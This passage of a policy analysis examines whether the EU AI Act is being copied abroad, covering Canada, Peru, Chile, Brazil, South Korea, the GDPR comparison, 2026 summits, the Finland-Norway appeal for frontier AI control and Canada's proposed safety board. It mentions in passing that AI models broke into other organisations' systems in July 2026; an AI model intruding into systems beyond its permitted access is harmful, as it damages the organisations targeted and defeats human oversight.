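Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which CEPA still described as pending, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Schwab and colleagues list no successor. A Canadian expert told them not to expect a general AI law because the government's priority is commercial use of AI. The expert added that Canada's voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* that the AI minister has instead pointed to planned rules on chatbots.

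CEPA reports that Peru has two AI laws that resemble the EU's, plus seventeen bills, but analysts it cites warn that the country lacks the oversight to enforce them. Schwab and colleagues looked at rules on general-purpose AI and found that Peru had only prohibitions in a criminal statute, with no definition of such models and no duty to evaluate them. The two accounts are compatible because Schwab and colleagues excluded laws that regulate AI in general. Peru seems to have followed the EU on AI as a whole but not adopted its rules on general-purpose models.

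Chile is the clearest example of a country copying the EU's AI Act and of the political opposition that copying can provoke. One expert described the government's text as closely modelled on the Act. Universities, companies and civil-society groups opposed the text at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

### Copying, shared sources or the same incidents

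A law can resemble the AI Act without being based on it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles for AI in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, note that the G20 based its own principles on the OECD's and that 193 countries adopted a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, so a country that took its definition from the OECD would appear to have copied the EU.

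In Brazil and South Korea, the EU's influence is hard to separate from other influences. Brazil's lower house passed an earlier AI bill in September 2021, and the deputy in charge said the original text drew on the OECD's recommendation, according to Veja's *Câmara dos Deputados aprova marco legal para a inteligência artificial*. The current bill includes parts of that one. South Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations is the same as California's, and California's governor signed SB 53 four months before the Korean decree. South Korea may have taken the idea of a threshold from the EU and the number from the United States.

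Similar vocabulary is also weak evidence that others are following the EU. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, observe that the African Union's 2024 AI strategy shares some of the AI Act's language but sorts risks differently, with categories that include environmental damage, such as electronic waste and pressure on water supplies, and threats to African values.

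Governments may also be reacting to the same events. After AI models broke into other organisations' systems in July 2026, any legislature had a reason to regulate them, whether or not it knew the AI Act. A study could look for signs that differ between the three explanations:

| Source of the rule | What the text would contain | What the dates would show |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act | Its peculiar details, such as the 10^25 threshold or separate duties for models and systems | Drafts that change after the EU's text changes |
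| The OECD or another shared source | Broad principles, in wording closer to the shared source | Similar provisions from before the Commission's 2021 proposal |
| The 2026 incidents | Rules on test environments and unreleased models, which the AI Act may not cover | New bills or amendments after July 2026 |

Unusual details are much better evidence of copying than common ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a law is equally likely to have been copied from the AI Act or written independently. If 90% of copied laws and 60% of independent ones require risk assessments, finding that requirement raises the probability of copying from 50% to only 60%. If 30% of copied laws but only 1% of independent ones use the 10^25 threshold, finding it raises the probability to about 97%. Not finding it lowers the probability only to about 41%, because most copied laws would change the number. No jurisdiction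 outside the EU in Schwab and colleagues' survey uses that threshold, but on these figures its absence is weak evidence against copying.

Golpayegani and colleagues combined hand coding with software that finds recurring topics to analyze thirteen documents from international bodies, eight of them from the EU. The same method could compare national laws with the AI Act and the OECD principles, and Schwab and colleagues have recorded the exact wording of the provisions they found. A study could not tell from shared topics who copied whom, however, so it would also need successive drafts and interviews with the people who wrote them; the Chilean finding came from an interview.

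### Why data protection may be a poor guide

People who expected the AI Act to spread usually had the GDPR in mind, which changed privacy policies around the world. Developers of language models still use GDPR terms in their own policies, but *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* found that only Mistral's documents explicitly mentioned the AI Act.

Foreign governments had a reason to copy the GDPR that they do not have for the AI Act. Personal data can flow freely from the EU to a country whose protections the Commission judges adequate, so a government that aligns its law with the EU's can give its own companies easier access to that data. Japan and South Korea have both obtained adequacy decisions. Under the AI Act, a Korean developer that sells a model in Europe must meet the EU's rules whatever Korean law requires. Japan aligned its privacy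 protections enough to get its decision but regulates general-purpose AI only through guidance, as one would expect if access to data was the main reason to align.

The politics also differ because many governments want to attract AI companies. Schwab and colleagues noticed that countries with stronger AI industries tend to choose voluntary rules, while Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the most demanding. A government that wants to copy the AI Act also has no finished example to study, because the EU has delayed the high-risk rules and began enforcing the frontier rules only four months ago.

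The comparison with the GDPR may also be unfair to the AI Act. The EU had a data-protection directive from 1995, so its privacy model had two decades to spread before the GDPR, while the AI Act is only two and a half years old. The shortage of laws modelled on the Act in 2026 is good evidence that it did not spread quickly, but weaker evidence that it never will.

### Agreement between governments

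The EU could also negotiate common rules. One binding international treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but has no rules specific to general-purpose models. Golpayegani and colleagues found that no signatory had ratified it by March 2026, though the EU, the UK, Canada and Japan had signed it.

The main AI meetings of summer 2026 did not produce common rules for frontier developers either, as Tanner and colleagues' account shows:

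- At the G7 summit in France in June, leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. Their texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process, the G7's own 2023 framework for developers of advanced AI.
- At a US-led summit in Washington the same month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. The EU joined the initiative behind the summit, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals.
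- In Geneva in July, all 193 UN members could take part in the same dialogue on AI for the first time. A UN panel of 40 scientists presented evidence but deliberately made no policy recommendations.
- In Shanghai later that month, China gathered signatures for its new AI organisation, but no Western country signed.

Before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity as the top priority, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments may therefore care more about access to AI than about restraining the companies that build it, which would make it harder for the EU to persuade them to follow its approach.

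The break-ins that summer gave safety more weight. On 21 September Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), the two countries called for mandatory testing and independent evaluation before release, and for UN members to explore an institution that could set and verify standards and convene governments when models cross certain thresholds.

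Twenty-two leaders endorsed the appeal, including Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, but the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. The text is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency but wants to keep the form open so that nobody rejects it just for belonging to the UN, according to the Greek report *AI* (enikos.gr).

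Six of the signatories outside the EU are also in Schwab and colleagues' survey: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. None of them requires developers to test models before release, and South Africa has no rules on general-purpose AI at all. These governments asked for an international rule stricter than their own laws. This may be reasonable, because a developer can ignore one small market more easily than twenty acting together. But endorsing a non-binding text also commits them to little. Governments that pass their own testing laws in the next year or two will have shown that they were serious.

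#### The US midterms

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Karadeglija reported. The US ambassador to the EU said that Washington would not accept regulation that stopped American companies from outpacing China, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. A week after Trump's speech, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the EU would keep seeking an international agreement anyway, the Armenian news site Mitk reported.

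EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI at a meeting in Dublin in November 2026 and agreed to return to the subject in February 2027, according to Report's *Costa* (2026), an Azerbaijani news story. Days later, the Financial Times' *EU renews push for global AI rules after midterms weaken Trump* (2026) reported that Brussels thought the US midterm elections that month had made a deal on global AI rules more attainable.

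The elections change less than that suggests. Trump remains president until January 2029, and the president negotiates international agreements. A treaty also needs two thirds of the Senate, more than the Democrats will have. Congress could help the EU more by passing a federal law with similar duties, which would make a later agreement less of a concession, but Trump could veto the law.

#### Canada's proposed board

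Canada has suggested an international body that might not need a treaty. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney called in September for a global "technology stability" body. His model is the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts and convened a meeting of G20 ministers on safety. Solomon said the new body would evaluate models before their release.

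That goes beyond what the Financial Stability Board does, and it would require access to unreleased models. If developers refused, the board would have to rely on its members' laws, and few likely members have a law that would help. Even the Commission's power to demand access may not apply until a model is on the EU market. The board could start with companies that volunteer, as the British institute does, but it would then depend on the goodwill of the developers it was checking.

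On 3 December Solomon said Canada wanted to set something up "very quickly" but did not say whether other governments had agreed to create the board, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).
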